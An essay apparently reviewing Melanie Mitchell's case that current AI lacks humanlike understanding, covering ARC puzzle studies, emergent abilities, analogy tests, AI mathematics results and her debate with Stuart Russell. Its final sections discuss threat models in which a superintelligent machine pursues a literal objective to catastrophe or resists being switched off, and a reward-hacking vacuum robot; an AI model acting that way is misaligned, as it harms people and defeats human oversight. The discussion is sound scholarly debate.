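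With images, by contrast, the scores made the models look worse at abstraction than they were. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, and their scores fell sharply. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the image tasks but got only 29% right, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% but got only 5.8% right. Even with text, nearly three quarters of o3's correct answers were based on the intended rule. The study therefore supports Mitchell's warning about scores much better than it would support a claim that these models cannot abstract.

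### Using a rule in more than one way

Someone who has really grasped a rule can do more with it than fill in the next grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five other uses of the rules behind 400 of the original ARC tasks. The model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge which of five new pairs follow it;
- invent a pair of its own;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
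- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", a term Marina Mancoridis and colleagues introduced in 2025. It describes a model that can define a concept correctly but fails to use it in ways that anyone who understood the definition could.

The five models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They scored between 63% and 89% on the ordinary puzzles but passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58% of tasks. On 50 new tasks, which the group wrote so that no model could have seen them in training, they passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score but passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5, which had scored more than nine points higher on the ordinary puzzles.

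These drops look worse than they are. A model that passes each of five unrelated tests 88% of the time will pass all five only about 53% of the time, even if it has no special trouble moving from one use of a rule to another. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to measure how much of the drop it leaves unexplained. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different uses of a rule, and in 20.2% of trials with five repeats of the same use. The gap is small, and it nearly disappears (15.0% against 14.4%) when the test in which the model invents its own pair is left out. Much of what looks like a failure to transfer a rule is probably general unreliability.

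When a model had written a correct program but then got another test wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected, since a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program, but the result does show that a model can state a rule correctly and still fail to follow it. People do this too, and the study didn't properly measure how often. For the new tasks, the group only checked that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve the ordinary puzzle. Many people who understand a rule could not write it as a Python program. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, which probably lowered their scores somewhat.

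*PotARCin* supports the earlier finding that a correct grid is weak evidence of a firm grasp of the rule, but it adds little evidence that machines differ from people in this respect.

The other follow-up gives a more mixed picture. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generated 1,600 new tasks for the same 16 concepts, and they checked each task by hand. The work began outside Mitchell's group but is only partly independent, because Beger and Yi are co-authors. Each task has ten test grids instead of three, so a wrong rule is less likely to pass by luck. The researchers tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

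The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23%. It did well on concepts that depend on position (83% for "center") and badly on those that require comparing or counting (36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count"). The language models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new tasks. The original has been public since 2023, so the models may have been trained on it, but the new counting tasks may also be harder.

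Mondorf and colleagues then recorded each model's internal activity just after it had read the three examples, and checked which tasks produced similar activity. Qwen's early layers grouped tasks with similar layouts. Its later layers grouped tasks that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when the rules and scenes were quite different. Two tasks with the same operation produced more similar activity than two with different operations in 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The figure barely changed when the researchers compared only tasks that looked alike. Grouping by Mitchell's concepts was weaker, at about 64%.

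So this model seems to represent something general about the puzzles, though its categories only partly match the ones people would use. The researchers have not shown that the model uses these representations to produce its answers. Still, it is not obvious why a system that only matched surface patterns would represent "recolour the objects inside the box" and "recolour the objects above the line" similarly. The low consistency supports the earlier finding, but the internal evidence is a reason not to conclude from it that the models have no abstractions at all.

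### What a full score leaves open

By 2026, according to Beger and colleagues, the best reasoning models scored close to the maximum on the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. This prompted the release of ARC-AGI-2, the harder set on which GPT-5.2 got about 23%, and ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in interactive settings.

Machines now score close to the maximum on the original test, which is evidence against the pessimism of 2023. Anyone who argued that current methods would never reach that level was wrong. Machines can now work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, and on the original kind of puzzle they do so more reliably than the average person. Memorized answers cannot easily explain this when the test grids are hidden.

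A score near 100% still doesn't show which rules a model used, and Beger and colleagues note that developers have trained some models on public ARC tasks. A model that practices on thousands of similar puzzles could learn habits that work well on grids and nowhere else. Two models that both score 98% may also differ greatly in what else they can do with a rule, and a saturated test can't detect that difference. But the Santa Fe results leave these questions open for the newest models. The study of stated rules covers models from 2025, and *PotARCin* tests no model newer than GPT-5.4. The shortcuts found in o3 are a reason to check newer models for shortcuts, but they aren't evidence that those models use them.

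### Clever Hans and the six principles

Mitchell thinks AI researchers could learn how to test AI systems from psychologists, who have long studied minds that cannot explain themselves. She made this case in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The abstract of the talk, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, describes babies, animals and AI as "alien intelligences". She borrowed the phrase from others, and credits the psychologist Michael Frank with suggesting that AI researchers look to the study of young children.

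Her favourite cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, 26 times for 14 plus 12. Many scientists believed he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. People had been unconsciously giving a small signal when he reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop there. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that Hans was a genius at reading human faces.

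She described a similar case in AI, in which a system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers very well. When somebody left out the diagrams as a control, the system could still answer the questions because their wording gave away the answers. Studies of babies have gone wrong in the same way. In one well-known experiment, babies preferred a character that helped another over one that got in its way, which looked like an early moral sense. Critics later found that the animation included a bounce, and the babies may have been responding to that, according to *invited talk cognitive capability evaluation*, a set of notes on the keynote.

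From such cases she drew six principles for assessing machine cognition:

1. Beware of anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human thoughts or intentions to things that may not have them. A monkey's "smile", for instance, is a grimace of fear.
2. Doubt your own hypothesis and run control experiments, as Pfungst did.
3. Write new variations of the test items, to see whether an ability is robust and general.
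4. Probe the system to find out why it gives the answers it does. It doesn't have to remain a black box.
5. Keep performance apart from competence.
6. Study the failures, and publish negative results instead of leaving them in a drawer.

Most psychologists would find this list unremarkable, and Mitchell calls part of it "Science 101". She thinks it needs repeating because few computer scientists learn to design experiments. She never had to take a course in experimental design herself.

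The principles also apply to Mitchell's own side. The claim that a model is using a shortcut is a hypothesis, and it needs controls as much as the claim that the model understands. The fifth principle applies to poor results as well as good ones, since a student who freezes in an exam may still know the subject. Her group mostly follows these principles. It published the image results, in which scores made the models look worse than they were, and its own calculation of how much of the *PotARCin* drop is arithmetic. Its work lacks independent replication, which Mitchell told Quanta Magazine is very important and which AI researchers seldom attempt.

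Hans is also an imperfect model for today's AI, because he could do no arithmetic without his cue, whereas GPT-5.2 still solved about two thirds of the ARC puzzles without the digits. A better comparison may be a student who partly understands the subject and partly relies on knowing what the examiner likes to ask.

### Does the route matter?

A critic might object that a machine need not think like a person. If it gets the right grid by some strange calculation, perhaps it has a different ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a similar view. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many sorts of goals in many sorts of environments, and predicts that AI will combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. On this view, we should expect odd mistakes and odd methods from an intelligent machine, and neither shows that it lacks intelligence.

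The critic is right that "unintended" does not mean "bad". Beger and colleagues do not count unintended rules as incorrect, and they accept that unhumanlike reasoning can be useful, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences. One of their examples supports the objection more than they acknowledge. For a task about inside and outside, Gemini treated a black area as outside if it was connected to the edge of the grid, and erased the magenta squares that touched it. They list this as a stand-in for the concept of containment, but "connected to the edge" is a good definition of "outside" that works for containers of any shape. (Gemini's full rule is less good, because it would only strip the rim from a thick magenta object.) The count of unintended rules therefore mixes brittle tricks with methods that might generalise quite well.

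The two differ in whether the method keeps working when incidental details change. Sorting colours by their code numbers fails if someone assigns the numbers differently, so it doesn't amount to a grasp of "middle", even an alien one. The edge-connection test still works with new colours, new shapes and bigger grids, so a system using it can reasonably be said to tell inside from outside. Researchers can test for this difference without deciding what counts as humanlike. They did so in the symbol experiment, and the results suggest that GPT-5.2 used both kinds of method.

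Of the two kinds of unintended rule, brittle tricks give a reason to expect failure outside the test, but a strange method that generalises does not, even if it falls short of humanlike understanding. Mitchell needs such a reason for her larger argument if the lack of understanding is to count against machines that outdo people at nearly everything.

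## Whether emergent abilities show understanding

As developers made large language models bigger, the models gained abilities that smaller ones lacked and that nobody had set out to teach them. Researchers call these abilities emergent, and some take them as a sign that the models understand the world. If those researchers are right, Mitchell's second premise is false, because it holds that recent gains in AI do not show humanlike understanding.

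People who call an ability emergent may mean that it appears suddenly once a model reaches a certain size, that developers did not train the model for it, or that it reveals a general understanding. None of these claims follows from the others. For example, a model could learn to add gradually, without being trained specifically for addition, and still not understand what numbers are for.

### Sudden jumps

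In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to sudden jumps in what language models can do as they get larger. They defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack and large ones have, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the small models. One example that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell recount in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) is three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

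A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that some of the jumps come from the way researchers score the test. Under the usual scoring, a sum with one wrong digit gets no credit. If the answer has four digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right with probability p⁴. The scores above of 1%, 8% and 80% would then correspond to getting about 32%, 53% and 95% of the digits right. Real errors are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect. With credit for each digit, the same models would seem to improve fairly steadily. The largest model is also more than thirteen times the size of the middle one, so performance could have improved gradually between those sizes.

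Krakauer and colleagues note that other studies have questioned how widely that reply applies. They add that another group traces many of the abilities to more ordinary causes, namely that larger models make better use of examples in a prompt and benefit more from extra training in following instructions.

The abilities are just as real if they grow smoothly. Someone who needs correct sums needs every digit to be right, and the largest model could usually manage that. Forecasters should care about the jumps too, since an ability that improves steadily on one measure may abruptly become useful or dangerous. But the shape of the curve doesn't show whether a model understands. Children can grasp a rule overnight or over months, and we say they understand it either way.

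### Abilities nobody trained for

Researchers have also described legal reasoning and skill with numbers as emergent, on the grounds that developers never trained the models for them. That claim is hard to establish when the training text covers much of the internet. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that language may work like a programming language, so that training on enough of it programs a model unintentionally.

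Mitchell made a similar point against Thomas Friedman, a New York Times columnist who had warned of an approaching superintelligence and called for the United States and China to regulate AI together. She published her reply, "Magical Thinking on AI", in her newsletter on 15 September 2025. Friedman had relied heavily on his friend Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*. The claims Mitchell examined included that AI systems had taught themselves new languages and that chatbots pursue hidden agendas. She answered that training data explained both kinds of example and that the claims had already been debunked. In her view, Friedman credited AI with mysterious powers when its abilities come from human data and relatively simple mechanisms.

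Her point about languages is good. If the training text contains a language, a model that speaks it has learned it in the usual way. But learning a language from a small share of the text and connecting it with what the model had learned in English would still be a considerable achievement. The appeal to simple mechanisms is weaker, because Mitchell and Crutchfield evolved cellular automata that solved a hard computing problem with very simple rules.

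(Hidden agendas raise a separate question, about goals, which does not depend on how a model acquires its abilities.)

### Copycat

Researchers have called reasoning by analogy, which Mitchell had studied since the 1980s, an emergent ability. Copycat, the program she wrote with Hofstadter, solves puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Most people answer ijl, because they see the last letter moving one step along the alphabet. A very literal solver might answer ijd, because the last letter changed to d.

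Copycat contains a network of concepts, such as "successor", "last" and "opposite", with related concepts close together. The program runs small pieces of code, chosen partly at random, that examine the letters and propose ways to link or group them. When one of them finds that b follows a, "successor" becomes more active, and the program searches more for other successors. A number called the temperature measures how badly the proposals so far fit together. While it is high, Copycat chooses among them more or less at random. As a consistent interpretation of the letters forms, the temperature falls and the program settles on an answer.

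The best puzzles are those where the obvious rule fails. If abc changes to abd, what should xyz change to? There is no letter after z, and Copycat may not wrap around to a. One of its answers is wyz. It matches the a at the start of the alphabet with the z at the end, which lets it swap other concepts for their opposites, so "last" becomes "first" and "next" becomes "previous". It then replaces the first letter, x, with the previous letter, w. Hofstadter and Mitchell called these swaps conceptual slippage, and many people find the answer rather beautiful.

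In 1990, Mitchell and Hofstadter published a paper on their program Copycat, titled "The emergence of understanding in a computer model of concepts and analogy-making". So Mitchell was once willing to use the words "emergence" and "understanding" about a machine. Copycat worked only with the alphabet and some concepts that its makers had put in by hand, and whatever understanding it had was limited to these. But its makers could look inside the program and see which concept it had swapped for a related one, which is harder to do with a language model.

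### The dispute over GPT-3's analogies

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 analogy problems that included letter strings, grids of digits modelled on a well-known intelligence test, and short stories. GPT-3 had not been trained on these tasks, yet it matched or outdid college students on most of them. The researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems.

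However, letter-string problems have been in print for decades, and the ordinary alphabet appears throughout a model's training text. An early reply, *Response* (2023), so tested GPT-3 and people with a shuffled alphabet, and disputed the claim that GPT-3 had a general ability. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made the test more systematic in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

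An example shows how such a test works. In the ordinary alphabet, if abcd changes to abce, then ijkl should change to ijkm. Now tell the solver to use an alphabet in which m and t have traded places:

a b c d e f g h i j k l **t** n o p q r s **m** u v w x y z

The first change is still abcd to abce, but ijkl should now become ijkt, because t comes after l in the altered alphabet. A solver that answers ijkm has reverted to the standard alphabet.

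Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and in another version replaced the letters with symbols in an arbitrary order. The problems also required zero to three extra steps, which they called generalizations, between the example and the new string. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the simplest problems, they collected 1,876 answers from people and 2,140 samples for the GPT models.

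People still did well on the simplest problems when the alphabet changed, whereas the models' accuracy fell sharply. The contrast was weaker on harder problems because people and models both struggled even with the ordinary alphabet. To check that the models had understood the instructions, Lewis and Mitchell also asked them which letter came next in each invented alphabet, and the models usually answered correctly.

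In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb and colleagues stood by their conclusion, arguing that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. A model has memorized that m follows l, but in a new alphabet it has to work out where l is before it can find the next letter, and language models of that period were notoriously bad at tracking positions in a list. When the researchers let a model write and run code, it could solve the altered problems. In the example above, a short program would find l in twelfth place, add one, and return the thirteenth letter, t.

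This is a strong reply because, although code can look up a letter's position, the models still had to infer that the last letter moves one step along the alphabet, whatever the alphabet is, and write that rule as a program. In Mitchell's own terms, the models may have had more competence than their performance showed.

The reply does not resolve the problem raised by the check on what the models knew. The models could usually name the next letter when asked directly, but still went wrong when they needed it as one step in an analogy. Finding several positions at once may have been too much for them, or they may have relied too heavily on the familiar alphabet, which would be closer to what Lewis and Mitchell suspected. Counting problems and a dependence on familiar material can also occur together, and success with code does not show whether one or both caused the errors. The new alphabets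 left the rule itself familiar, since "Replace the last letter with its successor" is the most famous rule in the genre, partly thanks to Hofstadter and Mitchell.

Webb and colleagues can still argue that these models did more than recall alphabetical sequences, even if, as Lewis and Mitchell argue, the models' ability was far less robust than a person's and success on the original problems had hidden this. Neither result is much evidence about later reasoning models, which routinely write out their steps.

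### What complexity science asks of the word

Krakauer and colleagues think most AI researchers use "emergence" too loosely. In complexity science, a property is emergent when a short description of the whole system predicts how it will behave without the details of its parts. For example, an engineer can predict how water will flow through a pipe without following individual molecules. An emergent property doesn't have to appear suddenly or unexpectedly. In a language model, the equivalent would be a fairly small set of internal variables that explains how the model does a task, so that researchers could ignore the billions of individual weights.

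They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone speaks of emergence:

- adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description;
- the system changes phase, as water does when it freezes;
- it forms compressed representations and makes use of them;
- it discovers a new set of basic elements from which it can build others;
- what it has learned on one task helps it with different ones.

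Showing emergence takes more evidence in systems that learn. Water molecules are simple and alike, and the patterns they form come from their interactions. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. They use "knowledge-in" for systems such as brains, economies and language models, which take in a great deal of structure from complicated surroundings. When a language model does something impressive, the structure behind it may simply have come from training. Its behaviour alone can't show whether it did, so someone has to examine the model's internal workings.

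The few researchers who have looked have found some promising cases. OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board, which seems to be the sort of compression the definition requires. Krakauer and colleagues are not yet convinced, since another study described the network's internal model as a large "bag of heuristics" and they see only weak evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves. They are more impressed by an experiment on a different kind of network, in which performance improved along with a qualitative change in internal organisation, and they call this an emergent capability.

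Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergent intelligence requires more than emergent capability. They define it as using compact concepts to solve a broad range of problems, with analogies carrying a concept from one field to another. Physicists did this with the inverse square law, which applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator is far better at arithmetic than any person, but it can't adapt one of its methods to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues consider language models closer to the calculator, with emergent capability at best, because the models need more resources to do more, whereas intelligent people do "more with less".

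Krakauer and colleagues also point to an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between symbols. Both could develop the same pattern of brain activity through long trial and error, but people developed it within minutes when given a few sentences of instruction. They wrote that nobody had shown this kind of change in a language model. This would be worth testing, since models follow new instructions without further training, and researchers could check whether their internal activity reorganises in a comparable way.

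The distinction between capability and intelligence is useful, but it is odd to require a possible threat to be efficient. A machine that solved problems in most fields by using vast amounts of data and electricity would be unintelligent by this definition but no less powerful. The paper also says there is "little reason to expect" intelligence from language models, because their developers have mainly trained them to do well on benchmarks. That is an inference from training, and by the paper's own standard, somebody who denies that a model contains compact concepts should look inside it too. When Mondorf and colleagues did so with their grid puzzles, they found some evidence of general representations.

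### The mathematics of 2026

Krakauer and colleagues chose as their example of intelligence a gifted mathematician who sees that seemingly different things are the same, but who may be poor at arithmetic. Recent AI results in mathematics are therefore awkward for their argument.

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal reasoning model had found a counterexample. Nine outside mathematicians, including the Fields medalist Tim Gowers, verified the result and wrote it up, and Will Sawin of Princeton then improved it, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*. Levent Alpöge later announced a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as his collaborator.

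Results on contest and benchmark problems have improved just as fast. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, specialised Google systems reached silver-medal level in 2024. A Google model that worked entirely in ordinary language reached gold in 2025, and The Indian Express reports perfect scores for several models in 2026, though the organisers did not certify them. FrontierMath, which Mitchell mentions in *Jagged Intelligence*, contains problems up to research level. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

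In the opinion piece *Is AI going to kill math?*, a research mathematician recounts that OpenAI then announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids, and released what it said were proofs of several hundred other major problems. These claims are recent, and a Navier-Stokes solution must withstand independent scrutiny to win the million-dollar prize. OpenAI itself warned that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

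Mitchell usually explains high scores in two ways, and neither fits the unit distance problem well. The first is that the model has seen the test before. In her June essay, she describes how GPT-4 excelled at programming problems published before its training ended and did much worse on later ones. But an open problem has no published answer to memorise. The second is that the model used a shortcut, as when a network judged skin lesions partly by whether the photograph included a ruler. But a shortcut like that would not get a false proof past the nine mathematicians who checked this one, because a proof has to be correct at every step.

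She offered neither explanation when Quanta Magazine asked her about the problem in July 2026, before the September results. She called the solution creative and said it reminded her of a program by Douglas Lenat, which she recalled as EURISKO, that generated hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas. Most were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She wondered how many wrong paths OpenAI's model had gone down, and how it had identified the right one. "How much of that is going on here? I don't know," she said. The question is reasonable, because a model that finds one proof after thousands of blind combinations deserves less credit for insight than one that soon works out why two branches of mathematics belong together, although human mathematicians also discard many failed attempts.

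She had also softened a complaint from 2021, when she found it strange that machines couldn't transfer their brilliance to anything outside their training. When Quanta Magazine reminded her of this, she said she no longer knew how to talk about transfer when a model had been "trained on everything", especially in mathematics. That is candid, but it removes one of the clearest tests of her view. If nobody can say what lies outside a model's training, no result can count for or against its ability to transfer what it learned.

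Her stronger evidence is that the same kind of system may still fail at much easier tasks. In one word problem that Mitchell quotes, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this. This is a clear case of jagged intelligence, but those models are older than the ones that produced the proofs, so the finding is weak evidence about whether the newest models would make the same mistake.

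A better test of mathematical understanding might be to question a model about a proof. At a Stanford symposium in spring 2026, the Fields medalist Terence Tao said that the right measure of a proof is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions" (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026). He was talking about whether people come to understand mathematics better, but the standard also suits machines. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that chatbots can write a coherent short story and then often fail in odd ways when asked about it. An examiner could ask the model which of the proof's assumptions it could drop, where the argument would break in three dimensions, and what a simpler case would look like. If the model answered as well as a good mathematician, it would be hard to deny that it understood the proof.

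A machine that excels at mathematics might still understand little else. Mitchell asked whether success in mathematics means that machines are on their way to taking over everything, or whether it is more like Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to no such takeover. She doubted that solving all of Erdős's problems would give the average person reason to fear for their job. Events so far give her view some support. In *Grant Sanderson*, Dwarkesh Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether a machine that won Olympiad gold would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson predicted that the medal would be just one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right.

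Deep Blue is a poor comparison in one respect, because today's language models also write programs, summarise documents and hold conversations. The better reason for caution is that a model can try a proof thousands of times and have each attempt checked, while most of life offers no such check. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that even physics has many open-ended questions that nobody has formulated well and that no proof could answer. Someone trying to outmanoeuvre a government would face many more such questions and would rarely get a second try.

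## Whether a superintelligence could lack common sense

Suppose somebody did build a machine that could outmanoeuvre a government. Mitchell's third premise is that it would understand people too well to wipe them out by mistake. She made this case in her 2019 essay for The New York Times, a reply to Stuart Russell and his lethal climate-control system. Her argument has roughly this form:

1. A machine that could defeat humanity would have to surpass people in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom.
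2. A machine with those abilities would understand what people mean by an instruction, including what they leave unsaid. Somebody who asks for less carbon dioxide takes it for granted that people will still be there to enjoy the climate.
3. Values and social judgment are part of general intelligence, so the machine would also act on this understanding.
4. A superintelligence would therefore not destroy humanity by taking an instruction literally.

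Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence includes social skills and wisdom, and a machine that had them could hardly misread a simple request. It is less obvious that the machine would act on what it understood. Mitchell based this part of her argument on human psychology. She thought that our supposed defects, such as emotions and "irrational" biases, may be what makes us generally intelligent social beings rather than narrow savants.

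She also thought Bostrom and Russell had imagined an odd hybrid that combined a mind more flexible than a person's with the speed, precision and programmability of a computer. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons do elaborate calculations all the time, but the person can't use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might likewise have no access to the arithmetic in its own circuits.

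Hofstadter was partly right. GPT-3 ran on chips built for fast arithmetic and still got about a fifth of three-digit addition problems wrong. But later models can write a short program to do the addition, as a person would use a calculator, so lacking direct access to the chips' arithmetic does little to limit them.

### Four fallacies about intelligence

Mitchell repeated the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), as part of a broader explanation of why forecasts about AI keep failing. In 1960, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recently, several car companies promised self-driving cars by 2020. Mitchell attributed such failures to four fallacies, although she listed five in a talk with the same title, according to the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and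 Artificial Systems* (2021).

One mistake Mitchell describes is treating success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, as people did when they hailed Deep Blue as the start of an AI revolution. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Another mistake is to assume that machines will find the same things easy or hard as people do. Researchers at Google DeepMind called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine, because it takes acting, language and a sense of what the other players are thinking. People overlook how hard such tasks are because they are hardly aware of the work their brains do when they see, move and talk.

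The third fallacy is "wishful mnemonics", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976. Programmers commit it when they name part of a program after the ability they hope it has. McDermott suggested that a programmer who has called a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands. Mitchell's examples include an IBM executive's claim that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset".

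The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain, which implies that a big enough computer with the right software would be intelligent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that understanding documents at a human level would probably take trillions of connections, and that he was sure "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell cites research on embodied cognition against this view.

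Mitchell argues directly against Bostrom and Russell only in her discussion of this last fallacy. The other three concern how fast AI is advancing and how well people can judge its progress. If she is right about them, superintelligence is further away than enthusiasts believe, but it would be no safer when it arrived. Russell responds to people who take comfort in the delay by comparing it to an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, since nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on how to stop it.

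A long delay would still support Mitchell's conclusion about the foreseeable future, but her evidence that there will be one has weakened since 2021. She listed conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the hardest challenges for machines, and chatbots now converse fluently. Her point about easy and hard things also gives some reason for concern. If advanced mathematics is easier for machines than charades, then finding flaws in software, or other expert work that could be dangerous if misused, may also be easier for them.

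Mitchell wrote that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a "pure rationality" separable from emotion and culture. This is a weaker objection than it sounds, because psychologists and neuroscientists study people and other animals, in which reasoning and emotion evolved together. They would find the two entangled whether or not a machine could have one without the other, just as someone who had studied only birds would find flight entangled with feathers. Mitchell's own conclusion is more careful, that it is "not at all clear" whether the attributes can be separated, which leaves open whether a superintelligence would be sensible.

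### Russell's answer

Russell thinks the danger lies in what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, he argues that people can't specify an objective completely and correctly, so a machine with superhuman abilities would pursue an incomplete one. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes him as writing in the book that he has "yet to see" a reasonable objection to the view that poorly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk.

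Russell thinks the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume already refuted the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find the right goals by itself. Hume held that reason can tell people how to get what they want but not what to want. Russell's modern example is a self-driving car, which would not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it became a better driver.

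The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued, much like Mitchell, that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell agreed that the machine might well be aware of them, but said they would be "none of its concern" if nobody had included them in its objective.

Russell and Mitchell appeared together on the Munk Debates podcast episode *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* in February 2021, two years before her public debate in Toronto. Russell compared a machine with a fixed objective to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and family as a result. According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, he said that a machine told only to maximise clicks on a web page is in effect told that the rest of the world doesn't matter. Mitchell replied that superintelligence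 was not a short-term risk, because "we are far from reaching that stage".

Mitchell also held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by an incomplete instruction, according to the blog post *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. In her view, a machine that used all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, and nobody should call it superhuman.

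The post suggests that by "intelligent" Russell meant able to steer events towards many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendly or helpful. If they disagreed only about the word, her argument would be no comfort, since a machine could kill everyone whether or not it deserved to be called intelligent. But she was also making a claim about what engineers can build, which could be right or wrong whatever anyone means by "intelligent". That spring she told Harris that she "would wager that it's impossible" to reach human-level intelligence without growing up in a human social and cultural world.

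### Learning values from behaviour

Russell's remedy, described in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, is to leave the machine uncertain about its true objective, which he expects to make it more controllable and deferential. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, but an uncertain one has a reason to allow it, because the person probably knows something about what people want that the machine doesn't. The machine would then learn more about what people want by observing how they behave.

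Mitchell examined this idea in "What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?", published in Quanta Magazine in December 2022. She began by describing an old computer on which she had learned to program. When a command produced an error, she could type "DWIM", for "Do What I Mean", and surprisingly often the computer could infer what she had intended. Most machines do not infer intentions this way. A programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture rewarded it for speed and penalized it for collisions on its front bumper, and it learned to drive backwards.

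She discusses a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a score and the machine looks for behaviour that earns a high one. Inverse reinforcement learning instead has the machine infer a score that would explain the behaviour it observes. If someone walks past two cafés every morning to reach a third, the third probably offers something they value, and the machine can then try to help them get it.

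Researchers taught a robot to do backflips by showing people short clips of its attempts and asking which looked best. The writer Brian Christian thought it was a small step from teaching backflips to teaching "helpfulness" or "kindness". Mitchell thought he underestimated the challenge. People want an AI system to be truthful, for example, but they may want it to withhold information to protect someone's privacy, spare someone's feelings or keep someone safe. People also act against their own values, and it isn't clear whose values the machine should learn.

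Mitchell raises a serious problem when she points out that people act against their values. A man who smokes while wishing he could stop looks much the same to an observer as a man who is happy to smoke. A machine has to assume something about how well people pursue what they want before it can infer their wants from their behaviour, and it can't check that assumption by watching more of the same behaviour.

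Christian's optimism about helpfulness has held up better than Mitchell expected. Developers now routinely train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer, a technique closely related to the backflip method, and the chatbots are often helpful. Russell also has a reply to the subtler cases. In a passage quoted in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he writes that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas the wrong way without causing a catastrophe, and that "The survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma". A machine could misjudge when a white lie is kind and still recognize that it should not kill everyone.

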